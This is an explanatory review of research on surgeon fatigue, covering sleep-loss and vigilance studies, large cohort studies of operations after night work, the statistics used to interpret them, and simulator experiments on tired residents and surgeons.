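# Surgeon fatigue and sustained attention in long operations

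## Kinds of fatigue and how their effects are measured

Surgeon fatigue is the loss of alertness and skill from lost sleep, night work or long hours of operating. Researchers have looked for its effects in reaction tests, on surgical simulators and in patients' records, and most of their findings concern surgeons who operate with their own hands. Robots can now perform some surgical steps on their own while a surgeon supervises. It is unclear whether these findings also apply to tired surgeons who mostly watch.

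The attending surgeon, who is fully qualified and responsible for the operation, does or directs the cutting and sewing. A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, often assists and performs parts of the procedure. A scrub nurse or technician passes instruments, and a circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, fetching supplies and keeping the record. The anesthesiologist, a doctor whose job is largely watching, keeps the patient unconscious and follows breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure on monitors. In the usual form of robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the table and steers the instruments with hand controls, while an assistant stands beside the patient.

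### Sources of fatigue

Surgeons tire in several ways at once. The pressure to sleep builds with each hour awake. Short nights add up to a sleep shortfall over days or weeks. The body clock lowers alertness in the small hours, even in someone who has slept well. Attention declines over minutes or hours of time on task, meaning time spent at one activity without a break. Muscles tire from standing, bending the neck and holding instruments still. *Impact of Timing During Simulated Vitreoretinal Surgery by Trainees*, a 2025 paper on eye surgery, cites studies in which muscular and mental fatigue both worsened fine motor control.

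Sleep researchers distinguish sleep deprivation from sleep restriction. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* defines deprivation as no sleep for at least one night. Restriction means shortened sleep on several nights in a row. Post-call surgeons, who work by day after a night on clinical duty, may have had a few broken hours of sleep or none, and may also have had a week of short nights before that.

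Time awake and the body clock combine in a fairly regular way to affect performance, through two processes described in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005). Sleep pressure rises for as long as a person stays awake and falls during sleep. The clock, a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning. The difference between the clock's push towards wakefulness and the sleep pressure roughly predicts how well someone will perform at a given hour. During the day both rise and roughly cancel, so alertness stays level from morning to evening. Alertness falls in people who stay up at night because the clock's push weakens while their sleep pressure keeps rising.

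Thirteen young men who stayed awake for 88 hours in a laboratory showed the effects of both time awake and time of day. Their reactions worsened with each day, but even after three nights without sleep they did better by day than by night. Lim and Dinges (2008) call the morning improvement "circadian rescue" in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*. A surgeon who has worked through the night should therefore react faster at eleven in the morning than at five, despite six more hours awake, though still more slowly than after a full night's sleep. Treating the two effects as independent is only an approximation, because long wakefulness also makes the nightly drop in performance larger.

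Thirteen other men in the same experiment took a two-hour nap every twelve hours, and their performance fell much less over the 88 hours. However, they performed badly just after waking, especially at night and as they lost more sleep. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, is directly relevant to a surgeon woken at three in the morning for an emergency.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

The standard measure of alertness in this research is the psychomotor vigilance test, a ten-minute reaction test. The person watches a small rectangle on a dark screen. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter starts running in the rectangle, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. The reaction time then stays on the screen for one second. Researchers treat a response that takes longer than 500 milliseconds, called a lapse, as a brief failure of attention.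 Rested people lapse occasionally, and lapses become longer and more frequent with fatigue. Some tired people stop responding for 30 seconds, which Lim and Dinges take to be true sleep. In an experiment with 14 adults who stayed awake for 42 hours, these sleep attacks first appeared at midnight, after 16 hours awake, and were most frequent at seven in the morning.

People hardly improve at this test with practice, which is a practical advantage over most other tests. On a test of adding and subtracting, for example, people who spent eight hours in bed each night kept improving over two weeks of repeated testing, while people who spent four hours in bed barely improved. Without the eight-hour group, the results would have suggested that short sleep did no harm. Surgeons also improve with repetition on simulators, so in a study without a rested comparison group, learning can hide the effects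 of fatigue.

Those arithmetic results come from a 2003 experiment on accumulated sleep loss by Van Dongen's group. The researchers randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 consecutive nights, kept them in the laboratory throughout and tested them every two hours while they were awake. They compared the results with those of the 13 men who had gone 88 hours without sleep. Lapses hardly changed in the eight-hour group but rose day after day in the other two groups, faster on four hours than on six.

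The paper's summary equates six hours or less a night with up to two nights of total sleep loss, which can make the effect of six-hour nights seem larger than it was. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a digest by a company in the shift-scheduling business, reports the groups separately. After 14 nights, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and only the four-hour group reached the level of two missed nights. In the researchers' statistical model, lapses grew almost in proportion to the hours a person spent awake beyond 15.84 a day, summed over the whole experiment. That implies an average need of about 8.2 hours of sleep a day, with wide differences between people.

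Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness did not fully reflect their decline in performance. On a standard sleepiness scale, ratings rose by more than two points over three days without sleep but by only about one point over 14 short nights, and the four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings although their test results differed. People on short sleep had mostly stopped noticing that they were getting worse. If the same holds for surgeons, a hospital that relies on them to report their own tiredness will detect fatigue from one sleepless night more reliably than fatigue from weeks of short sleep.

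*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes an experiment by another laboratory, in which 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Reaction speed fell steadily in the three-hour group, but in the five-hour and seven-hour groups it fell and then seemed to level off. It is still unclear whether the impairment from moderate sleep loss keeps growing or eventually stops. Short sleep impaired performance in both experiments, and people had not fully recovered after two or three nights of eight hours in bed. Neither experiment included surgeons. Van Dongen's volunteers were healthy, 21 to 38 years old and nearly all male, and they had no caffeine and no work to do.

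Averages also hide differences between people. Van Dongen and Dinges describe 19 adults who twice went 36 hours without sleep, some weeks apart. One person's results barely worsened either time, while another's worsened sharply both times. These stable differences accounted for 67.5% of the variation in lapses, and performance when rested predicted little of that variation. The people whose reactions suffered most were not necessarily those whose working memory suffered most, so a reaction test cannot show how fatigue affects every skill an operation requires.

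### Watching for rare signals

Lapses become more frequent as the test goes on. A 20-minute version produces far more than twice as many as a ten-minute one, and sleep loss makes performance decline faster. Lim and Dinges cite a comparison in which performance fell further over time on a monotonous monitoring task than in a driving simulator. One explanation is that an absorbing task holds attention by itself, whereas a dull one requires people to keep shutting out distractions, which they do badly when tired. Rewards can also reverse some of the decline. Operations are absorbing and the stakes are high, which is a reason to expect surgeons to sustain attention better than laboratory volunteers while they are the ones operating.

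Vigilance in the strict sense is the ability to keep noticing rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. The reaction test does not quite measure it, because its signals arrive every few seconds. The study of vigilance began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more and more submarines as their watch went on, even though they were trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a clock-like display whose pointer moved in equal steps, and had people watch it for two hours and report each occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 National Academies volume, reports that detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found it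 with many kinds of display, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or may see as well as before but grow reluctant to report anything doubtful, which lowers both detections and false alarms. The review adds a simpler possibility, that people stop attending for stretches because they look away, daydream or doze. It notes that this is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two combined. The cause affects which remedies would work, since a clearer display would help someone who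 cannot distinguish the signal but do little for someone who has stopped attending.

The laboratory result does not carry over to every job. In several experiments with complex displays, where a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 sources, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. In another, people who had practised spotting a signal until it became automatic showed no decrement. An experienced surgeon has had years of such practice at watching for bleeding, but may have had little or none at spotting a robot's mistakes.

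Fatigue researchers make a related distinction between active and passive fatigue. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, a comparison of methods for assessing fatigue, traces the distinction to work that defined active fatigue as the result of continuously adjusting perception and movement for a long time, and passive fatigue as the result of long periods with little to do. *Application of Filter Bank to Improve Fatigue Monitoring*, a 2026 paper on wearable brain sensors, gives surgery as an example of active fatigue and long-haul driving as an example of passive fatigue.

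In driving, automation can replace fatigue from effort with passive fatigue. A car that controls its own steering and speed spares the driver effort, but *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver's Passive Task-Related Fatigue* reports from earlier studies that a driver who still has to monitor the car can become slower to brake and steer. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers' responses on a detection task began to worsen after 40 minutes of automated driving. This evidence applies to surgeons only by analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a surgeon will be more alert when a robot reduces the work.

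### From fatigue to harm

Fatigue lowers a surgeon's alertness, which can worsen performance, which can lead to an error, which can harm the patient. Studies measure different steps in this chain, and the effect of fatigue tends to be smaller at later steps. A tired surgeon can compensate by making more effort or working more slowly. Many clumsy movements have no consequence, and a colleague may notice those that would otherwise cause harm. Patients survive some errors unharmed, and many complications arise from the illness or the operation itself rather than from an error.

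Published studies show the effects of fatigue more clearly in simulator tests and self-reported errors than in patient outcomes. *A well-rested scalpel*, a 2025 proposal for guidelines on surgeon fatigue, reports that technical performance on simulators falls by 11% to 32% after lost sleep, but that only about a third of clinical studies report more complications when surgeons are fatigued. A 2025 review of reviews, *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, found fatigue linked to errors that clinicians themselves reported, while the one meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) it cites on sleep-deprived surgeons showed no significant difference in deaths or complications. Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, describe a lack of consensus in the field. Skill and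 teamwork may protect patients from some of the effects of fatigue. Deaths and major complications may also be too rare, and too dependent on other causes, to reveal a modest loss of attention.

### Reading the results

An invented example shows what the usual statistics mean. Suppose rested surgeons perform 1,000 operations and 50 patients have a complication, while post-call surgeons perform another 1,000 and 60 patients have one. The risk of a complication is 5% with rested surgeons and 6% with post-call surgeons.

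- The relative risk is one risk divided by the other, here 1.2, or 20% higher.
- The absolute difference is one risk minus the other, here one percentage point, or one more complication per 100 operations.
- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning patients with a complication divided by patients without: 60/940 against 50/950, which gives 1.21.

The odds ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal when an outcome is uncommon, but they differ more when it is common. With risks of 60% and 50%, for example, the relative risk is 1.2 but the odds ratio is 1.5, so a reader who mistook the odds ratio for a relative risk would overestimate the effect.

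A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the relative risk of 1.2, the interval is about 0.83 to 1.73. The data are compatible with no effect and with a rise of more than 70%, so readers could conclude little about whether fatigue is safe from a report of "no significant difference". Ten times as many operations with the same percentages would narrow the interval to roughly 1.07 to 1.35. Researchers who lack such numbers often use a composite outcome, which counts patients who had any of several bad events. This makes events more frequent, but minor ones can dominate the total.

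Even a precise relative risk does not show what caused the difference. If surgeons' errors caused 10 of the 50 complications in the rested group, fatigue that doubled those errors would add 10 and produce the 60 in the post-call group, so a doubling of errors would appear as a 20% rise in complications. But case mix, the differences in patients and procedures between the two groups, could produce the same totals without any effect of fatigue. Suppose that complications follow 13% of emergencies and 3% of planned operations. If the rested surgeons had 200 emergencies among their 1,000 operations and the post-call surgeons had 300 among theirs, the totals would be 50 and 60.

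Researchers can adjust statistically for whichever of these differences the records contain. They can also make a within-surgeon comparison, which compares a surgeon's post-call operations with the same surgeon's operations on other days. This controls for whatever stays constant about the surgeon, such as skill, and usually for the hospital and specialty too, but not for what changes from day to day. A surgeon may see more emergencies after a night on call, or may postpone the hardest planned case because of tiredness. Postponing hard cases would hide a real effect of fatigue.

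## Operations the day after a night at work

Surgeons who cover the night often have planned operations the next day. Researchers can use billing and hospital records to compare a surgeon's results after a night at work with the same surgeon's results on other days. In two very large studies of this kind, patients fared no worse when their surgeon had worked the night before.

### The Ontario and US cohorts

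*Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), by Govindarajan and colleagues, covered 38,978 patients in Ontario, Canada. The researchers identified patients whose doctor had treated someone between midnight and 7 a.m. before performing their planned daytime procedure. They matched each of them with a patient who had the same procedure from the same doctor on a day without such night work. According to ECRI (2015), a patient-safety organisation, the records ran from 2007 to 2011 and covered 12 procedures, ranging from gallbladder removal to coronary bypass and brain surgery. Comparing patients of the same doctor should have kept differences in skill between doctors from distorting the result.

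Of the patients whose doctor had worked after midnight, 22.2% died, had a complication or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 22.4% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.03. At the top of the interval, the rate after night work would be about 22.9%, half a percentage point above the comparison group. 2 Minute Medicine, a news service in which physicians summarise medical papers, gives complication rates of 18.1% after night work and 18.2% in the comparison group, readmission rates of 6.6% and 7.1%, and a death rate of 1.1% in both groups.

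A US registry study published in 2022 covered 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 attending surgeons at 20 institutions between 2010 and 2020. In 13,098 of these operations (2.6%), the surgeon had also operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the night before. After adjustment, 5.89% of patients died in hospital or had a major complication (sepsis, pneumonia, heart attack, stroke or blood clot) when the surgeon had operated overnight, compared with 5.87% when the same surgeon had not. The difference was 0.02 percentage points (confidence interval −0.47 to 0.51).

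2 Minute Medicine gives an unadjusted gap of 4.06 percentage points (interval 2.86 to 5.27), which would put the two rates near 10% and 6%. The researchers adjusted for the type of operation, the patient's age and other illnesses, and the surgeon. For the surgeon they used fixed effects, which give each surgeon a separate baseline so that the comparison is between operations by the same surgeon.

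Case mix alone can produce a gap of that size, because surgeons who operate at night tend to do riskier work by day as well. Suppose fatigue has no effect on complication rates, which are 10% for a transplant surgeon and 2% for each of a group of hernia surgeons. The transplant surgeon performs 100 of 1,000 daytime operations after a night's operating, and the hernia surgeons perform 50 of 5,000. Complications then occur in 11 of the 150 patients treated after night work (7.3%) and 189 of the other 5,850 (3.2%). This gap of 4.1 percentage points disappears when each surgeon's operations after night work are compared with the same surgeon's other daytime operations.

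The actual adjustment had to be very accurate to be useful here. If it had missed one-twentieth of the original gap, the error would have been 0.2 points, about as large as a plausible effect of fatigue. The error could have gone in either direction, and a confidence interval would not reflect it because the interval covers only chance.

Harm should be easiest to see among patients whose surgeon had operated for most of the night. When surgeons had worked six to eight hours overnight, the adjusted rate of death or major complications was 0.65 percentage points lower than usual (confidence interval, 2.27 points lower to 0.97 points higher). The US researchers also had no data on patients after discharge. The Ontario data partly fill that gap because they include readmissions to any hospital in the province.

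### How small an effect the US study could detect

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, which means that if an effect of a given size is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A simple test gives a rough idea of the effect the US study could detect. It assumes that the operations are independent of one another, that about 5.87% of patients in both groups have the outcome, and that the researchers compare the two percentages directly at the conventional 5% threshold. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray by chance, is then:

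√[0.0587 × 0.9413 × (1/13,098 + 1/485,136)] ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points.

For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power), or about 0.6 percentage points. The published confidence interval is slightly wider than this simple test implies, and calculating from that interval instead gives about 0.7 points.

To see how much harm fatigue would have to do to produce a rise of that size, suppose that one complication in five stems from the surgeon's performance and the rest from the illness, the patient's general health or care on the ward, and that fatigue increases the surgeon's share by a fifth. Nobody has measured either figure in these patients, and both serve only to show the scale. The surgeon's performance would then account for 1.18 points of the 5.9% complication rate, and fatigue would add about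 0.24 points.

Over 13,098 operations, this effect would cause about 31 more patients, or one in 420, to die or have a major complication, on top of roughly 770. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 27 in either direction. The study would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect. It would have needed some 80,000 operations after night work, six times as many, to have a good chance. Assuming one in five of these outcomes are due to the surgeon, fatigue would have had to increase the surgeon-related ones by about half before the study could reliably detect the change.

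Applied to a rate of 22.4%, these assumptions predict a rise of 0.9 percentage points, but the top of the Ontario interval is half a point. So either the surgeon's performance accounts for fewer than one in five of the events counted there, which is plausible for a broad list that includes readmissions, or fatigue raises the number of events due to performance by less than a fifth, or many of the doctors who worked after midnight were not very tired. If only half of them had lost enough sleep to matter, the predicted rise would be 0.45 points, which is within the interval.

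A composite outcome can also hide a change in its rarest component. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports that in the same US registry, the composite outcome rate was about the same when anesthesiologists had worked for 16 hours or longer, but slightly more patients died.

### Opportunity to sleep

Neither cohort shows how long anyone slept. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2009) came closer to showing this in *Risks of complications by attending physicians after performing nighttime procedures*. They studied 86 surgeons and 134 obstetricians who had performed a procedure between midnight and 6 a.m. and another the next day. They matched each of 1,876 daytime procedures after night work with up to five of the same type that the same doctor performed on days that did not follow a night procedure. Reviewers who did not know which group a patient belonged to decided what counted as a complication.

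Overall, complication rates were close, at 5.4% after night work and 4.9% otherwise (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.41). Each doctor's opportunity to sleep was the time from the end of the night procedure to the start of the first one the next day. When it was six hours or less, 82 of 1,317 patients (6.2%) had a complication, compared with 19 of 559 (3.4%) when it was longer (odds ratio 1.72, confidence interval 1.02 to 2.89).

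This is the best-known sign of harm in attending surgeons' own results, but it deserves some caution. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect. Both sets of procedures followed night work, so the comparison lacks the matching that makes the overall result credible. The better-rested group, with more than six hours, also had fewer complications than doctors who had not operated at night (3.4% against 4.9%), which extra sleep can hardly explain. At 4.9%, that group would have had about 27 complications instead of 19. Part of the contrast therefore probably comes from an unusually good result in that group, through chance or easier cases.

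Still, 6.2% is higher than 4.9%, and the complication rate was also higher for procedures that doctors finished after more than 12 hours of work (6.5%) than for those finished sooner (4.3%), although the second difference could be due to chance. The data can still reasonably be read as showing an effect of fatigue after short sleep opportunities, but a smaller one than the odds ratio of 1.72 would indicate.

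A study from a trauma center in Memphis identified more reliably who had worked overnight. Its post-call surgeons had spent the whole night on duty in the hospital, whereas in Ontario a single billed service after midnight counted as night work. The researchers reviewed 869 planned hernia repairs, gallbladder removals and bowel operations, 132 of them performed after a night shift. The complication rate was 13.7% post-call and 13.5% otherwise. Only nine surgeons took part, according to MDedge's *Night on call has no effect on next-day operations*, a report from the meeting where the researchers presented the work. It quotes the lead surgeon, Martin Croce, as seeing "no compelling evidence to mandate work-hour restrictions" for attending general surgeons.

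The study included only 132 post-call operations, so its result is a weak basis for reassurance. By the same simple test, it had 80% power only for a rise of about nine percentage points, from 13.5% to more than 22%, so it could not reliably detect the modest loss that sleep research would predict. One of the researchers also warned against applying the result to more complex operations.

### Surgeons under observation

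In *Impact of sleep deficiency on surgical performance*, Quan, Landrigan and colleagues (2023) placed observers in the operating room to look for effects of fatigue that precede complications and so don't appear in complication records. They recruited 60 attending surgeons and obstetricians from eight hospitals and watched each perform up to five operations post-call and up to five on other days. An operation counted as post-call if it took place on a morning after the surgeon had done at least two hours of clinical work between midnight and 7 a.m. The most common procedures were cesarean sections and hernia repairs, and operations lasted a little over an hour on average. The paper's tables list 360 operations, 150 post-call and 210 on other days, though its abstract gives the total as 362.

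Two observers attended each operation, a physician and a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another. They logged errors without knowing whether the surgeon had worked the night before. Two other physicians, who did not know either, judged the clinical errors. Surgeons, nurses and anesthesiologists also reported errors, and the researchers searched the patients' charts for any others. The human-factors observer also rated four of the surgeon's non-technical skills on a four-point scale: situation awareness (noticing and understanding what is going on), decision-making, communication and teamwork, and leadership.

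Surgeons slept an average of 4.98 hours before post-call operations and 6.68 hours before others. The estimated number of errors was about three times as high post-call, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 16 times and the difference was not statistically significant. Quan and colleagues recorded only a few errors, fewer than they had planned for. They acknowledge that their observers may have missed subtle mistakes because they could not always see the operating field and the physician observer was not a surgeon. The data are compatible with a large rise in errors, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether post-call surgeons make more of them.

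The ratings differed more clearly. Observers gave the top score for situation awareness in 81% of other operations but in only 63% of post-call ones. They rated it marginal or poor in 4 of 201 other operations and 18 of 142 post-call ones. Decision-making got the top score in 90% of other operations and 82% of post-call ones, and communication and teamwork in 70% and 61%. Leadership scores hardly differed.

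An effect on situation awareness is close to what sleep laboratory research would lead us to expect, because situation awareness depends on sustained attention. It is also the skill a surgeon needs most when watching rather than operating. The finding is more credible because the observers did not know who was tired.

Two features of the data weaken this evidence. Events that reflected the difficulty or complexity of the procedure were about three times as common in post-call operations, and a surgeon may look less in command of a harder case. The researchers adjusted the post-call comparison of ratings for hospital and for the presence of a resident, but apparently not for those events, and they did not record patients' characteristics. Hours of sleep also predicted the ratings less well than the abstract suggests. The abstract links fewer hours of sleep to lower ratings for situation awareness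 and decision-making, but in the adjusted results the link was statistically significant only for communication and teamwork, where each additional hour of sleep raised the odds of a higher rating by 20%. The other two ratings also tended to be lower after less sleep, but this could have been due to chance.

The count of communication problems, such as misunderstandings or disagreements about how to proceed, supports the finding on teamwork. There were 20 such problems in the 150 post-call operations and 16 in the other 210. That difference was not significant, but the number of problems fell by about a fifth for each additional hour the surgeon had slept.

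### Longer or shorter operations

Quan and colleagues argue that tired surgeons made up for lost sleep by working more slowly. When surgeons rated their own alertness from 0 (sleepy) to 100 (alert), a rating 20 points lower was associated with an operation about 11 minutes longer after adjustment. In the US registry study, however, operations were shorter after a night's operating, lasting 112.7 minutes against 117.4 for the same surgeons on other days. The researchers thought the difference of 4.7 minutes (interval 0.8 to 8.7) was unlikely to matter.

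The finding of slower work is the weaker of the two. It rests mainly on 19 operations on blood vessels. Without them, the adjusted effect of a rating 20 points lower shrinks to less than two minutes and could be due to chance. Hours of sleep, quality of sleep and number of awakenings had no detectable relation to the length of the operation. The figures do not support the researchers' statement in their discussion that fewer hours of sleep went with longer operations.

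It is also unclear whether low alertness made operations long and difficult or whether long, difficult operations left surgeons less alert, because surgeons rated their alertness at the end of each operation. Repairing an artery for several hours would tire even a well-rested surgeon.

The two measures are also not interchangeable, because a surgeon can operate half the night and feel alert in the morning, or feel sleepy after a night off. The shorter operations in the US data could reflect haste, since Quan and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people short of sleep gave up accuracy for speed on some tasks. They could equally reflect simpler cases within the same type of operation, which the adjustment for operation type would miss. The Ontario researchers found no difference in the length of procedures. Together, the three studies offer little evidence that surgeons slow down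 after a night at work.

### Compensation and its rivals

Surgeons could still compensate without taking longer, by concentrating harder, checking more often or relying on colleagues. If they do, that would explain why ratings fell without a visible rise in complications, since the surgeon would lose some awareness but, with the team, make up for it before it affected the patient.

Rothschild told ABC News, in *Tired Doctors More Prone to Errors*, that operating after a night without enough rest might be riskiest in hospitals with no backup or resident doctors to help a tired attending physician. If residents protect patients from a tired surgeon, night work should do more harm in non-teaching hospitals, which have fewer residents. But in the Ontario data, the odds ratio was 1.00 in teaching hospitals and 0.98 elsewhere. This does not support the idea, though the test is imperfect because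 other hospitals still have nurses, assistants and anesthesiologists who can catch mistakes.

Nobody has shown directly that surgeons compensate for fatigue after a night at work. Researchers mostly infer it from the absence of harm, which has at least two other possible explanations.

Night work is a poor proxy for lost sleep. In Ontario, billing codes did not show how long the doctor had been up, so a doctor who saw one patient at half past midnight and then slept until seven counted the same as one who operated until dawn. In the study by Rothschild and colleagues, 30% of the procedures after night work followed a gap of more than six hours. In the study by Quan and colleagues, every post-call surgeon had worked for at least two hours at night, yet they lost only 1.7 hours of sleep on average. Quan and colleagues point out that losing about that much sleep every night for two weeks impairs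 thinking, but that one such night does little.

The comparison surgeons were not fully rested either. They slept an average of 6.68 hours, well short of the 8.2 hours that Van Dongen's group estimated people need. The limbic's *Surgeon 'social jet lag' poses safety risk for patients* reports a similar average of 6 hours 37 minutes on work days among 38 experienced French surgeons. Some surgeons who did not operate overnight may also have answered calls or seen patients, which the US study would have missed. Both problems shrink the difference between the groups and push the result towards no effect. Many other studies of real operations also had no direct measure of sleep loss, according to *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, a 2026 paper.

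The other possible explanation is selection. A surgeon who has been up all night may cancel the morning's operation, swap with a colleague or let a senior resident do more of it. Billing data omit operations that a surgeon called off, a gap that Patient Safety Solutions' *Surgery Previous Night Does Not Impact Attending Surgeon Next Day* (2015) lists among the limits of the Ontario study. If the most exhausted surgeons did not operate, the study compared rested surgeons with those who had worked overnight but felt fit enough to operate. Delegation would be equally hard to detect, because records name the attending surgeon and may not show who operated.

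In *Outcomes of nonemergency cardiac surgery after overnight operative workload*, Bauer, Pienta and colleagues used a statewide database to examine 56,272 scheduled heart operations that were the surgeon's first of the day. Only 239 (0.4%) followed an operation that the same surgeon had finished after midnight. Of those patients, 13.4% died or had a major complication, compared with 12.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cases. The researchers concluded that surgeons judge correctly whether they are fit to operate.

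Their data do not record those decisions, though. The 0.4% could mean that tired surgeons rearrange their morning operations, or only that heart surgeons rarely operate past midnight before a scheduled case. The two groups had nearly the same predicted risk (11.3% and 11.7%), so surgeons do not seem to have kept only the healthier patients after a night at work. They could still have cancelled operations according to how they felt, whatever the patient's risk, and the predicted risk would not show this.

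Surgeons can seldom postpone emergency operations, so these provide a better check. *Can acute care surgeons perform while fatigued?* (2018) compared fatigued and rested surgeons at several centers. Mortality was 12.1% in both groups, and 46.9% of the fatigued surgeons' patients had major complications, compared with 48.9% of the rested surgeons' patients. This makes it less likely that cancellations alone explain the absence of harm. But in patients this ill, the surgeon's alertness probably accounts for a smaller share of bad outcomes than in planned surgery, so a modest effect would be even harder to detect.

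If surgeons compensate for fatigue, a tired surgeon may be reasonably safe even when obliged to operate. If they instead avoid harm by cancelling operations or handing them over, the good results depend on their freedom to do so, and a hospital that made cancelling difficult could not expect the same results. Surgeons in the studies of planned surgery mostly had that choice.

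## Simulator tests after a night on call

Simulators avoid many of the problems that make hospital records hard to interpret. Every surgeon performs the same task, no colleague can step in, and nobody can postpone the difficult cases. Researchers can also test the same surgeon rested and tired, a few days or weeks apart. Most of these studies concern laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with long, thin instruments and follows them on a screen.

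In a virtual-reality trainer, the surgeon moves a pair of instrument handles, and sensors reproduce the movements on the screen. The tasks are simplified pieces of an operation, such as grasping a small object and placing it in a target. The computer records how long each task takes, how many errors the surgeon makes (such as dropping the object) and how much the instruments move beyond what the task requires. Researchers treat this extra movement as a sign of poor control.

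### Residents before and after a night shift

Grantcharov, Bardram and colleagues (2001), in *Laparoscopic performance after one night on call in a surgical department*, tested all 14 residents in a Danish department. The residents had little experience of keyhole surgery, and at least half had never removed a gallbladder this way. Each practised six tasks nine times on the trainer. They then repeated the tasks once during a normal working day and once at 9.30 a.m. after a night shift that had begun at 3.30 the previous afternoon. Only residents who had slept less than three hours on call could take part, and they slept a median of 1.5 hours.

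After the night on call, the residents were slower on five of the six tasks. On the hardest task, which combines elements of most of the others, their time rose from 18.2 to 23.8 seconds, errors from 1.4 to 3.5 and unnecessary movements from 6.1 to 8.2. Performance was significantly worse after the night shift in nine of the 18 comparisons (three measures on each of six tasks), whereas chance alone would produce about one significant difference. The rested test seems to have come first for everyone, so any further learning would have improved the later scores and hidden part of the decline. However, the residents knew they had been up all night, and some may have done worse because they expected to.

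An earlier, smaller experiment had similar results. Six residents took 14% longer and made 20% more errors when short of sleep than after an undisturbed night, according to a review by Banfi, Coletto and colleagues (2019), *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity*. In the original paper, *Effect of sleep deprivation on surgeons' dexterity on laparoscopy simulator*, Taffinder, McManus and colleagues (1998) concluded that lost sleep impaired the residents by increasing stress rather than by lowering alertness. Six people are too few to settle that, but if it is right, a surgeon could do well on a reaction test and still handle instruments badly.

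Banfi and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by Eastridge's group, in which 35 residents made more total errors after a night on call than before it. They cite another study in which nine experienced gynecologists did about as badly on three keyhole exercises after less than three hours' sleep as with a blood alcohol level above the legal driving limit. Three experts who watched without knowing the surgeon's condition noticed worse performance only in the hardest exercise.

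### A night shift without measurable loss

Amirian, Andersen and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *Laparoscopic Skills and Cognitive Function are not Affected in Surgeons*, a study at another Danish hospital. They tested 30 doctors, ranging from interns (newly qualified doctors) to attending surgeons, at 8 a.m. before a 17-hour night shift and at 4 a.m. during it. The doctors slept a median of 51 minutes on call, compared with 390 minutes the night before, according to Amirian's doctoral thesis (2014). They were much sleepier at 4 a.m., but they completed a simulated operation for ectopic pregnancy just as quickly, without moving the instruments more or causing more blood loss.

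The surgeons also took the d2 test of attention, a timed paper test in which people cross out certain characters among similar ones. They scored better at 4 a.m. than they had at 8 a.m. on all but one measure. Amirian suggests that they improved because they had taken the test before.

Another study in Banfi's review supports that explanation. Schlosser's group gave the d2 test to 38 surgeons before a 24-hour shift, after it and again after a day's rest, always between 9 and 10 a.m. Scores rose steadily across the three sessions, whether the surgeons were tired or rested. In the 17-hour study, all the surgeons took the tired test second and none took a repeat test after rest, so a gain from practice could have hidden a loss from fatigue.

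In a further test, the surgeons prescribed ten drugs in the hospital's own software, and neither their speed nor their errors changed. Nobody had checked beforehand that this exercise could detect fatigue, so the result adds little evidence.

Amirian concludes that surgeons can compensate for sleep loss during a shift of this length. They may also have been less sleep-deprived than the 51 minutes suggests, because they had slept during the day before the shift began. The simulated operation took only two or three minutes. The researchers had the surgeons repeat it for half an hour to tire them, but Amirian concedes that the repetition may have made the task routine and errors less likely.

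### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies had few participants, which explains much of the disagreement among them. If a night on call slowed residents by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people, some would slow down a great deal and others would speed up. A study of nine residents, each tested rested and tired, would then have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 34 residents. Two of the studies in Banfi's review that found no loss had nine participants each.

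Reijmerink and colleagues judged the studies in their systematic review too different to pool, so they counted results instead. Of 24 simulator studies, 11 found that fatigue made performance worse, 12 found no clear effect and one found better cognitive performance. The 24 studies included only 460 simulated procedures, or about 19 per study.

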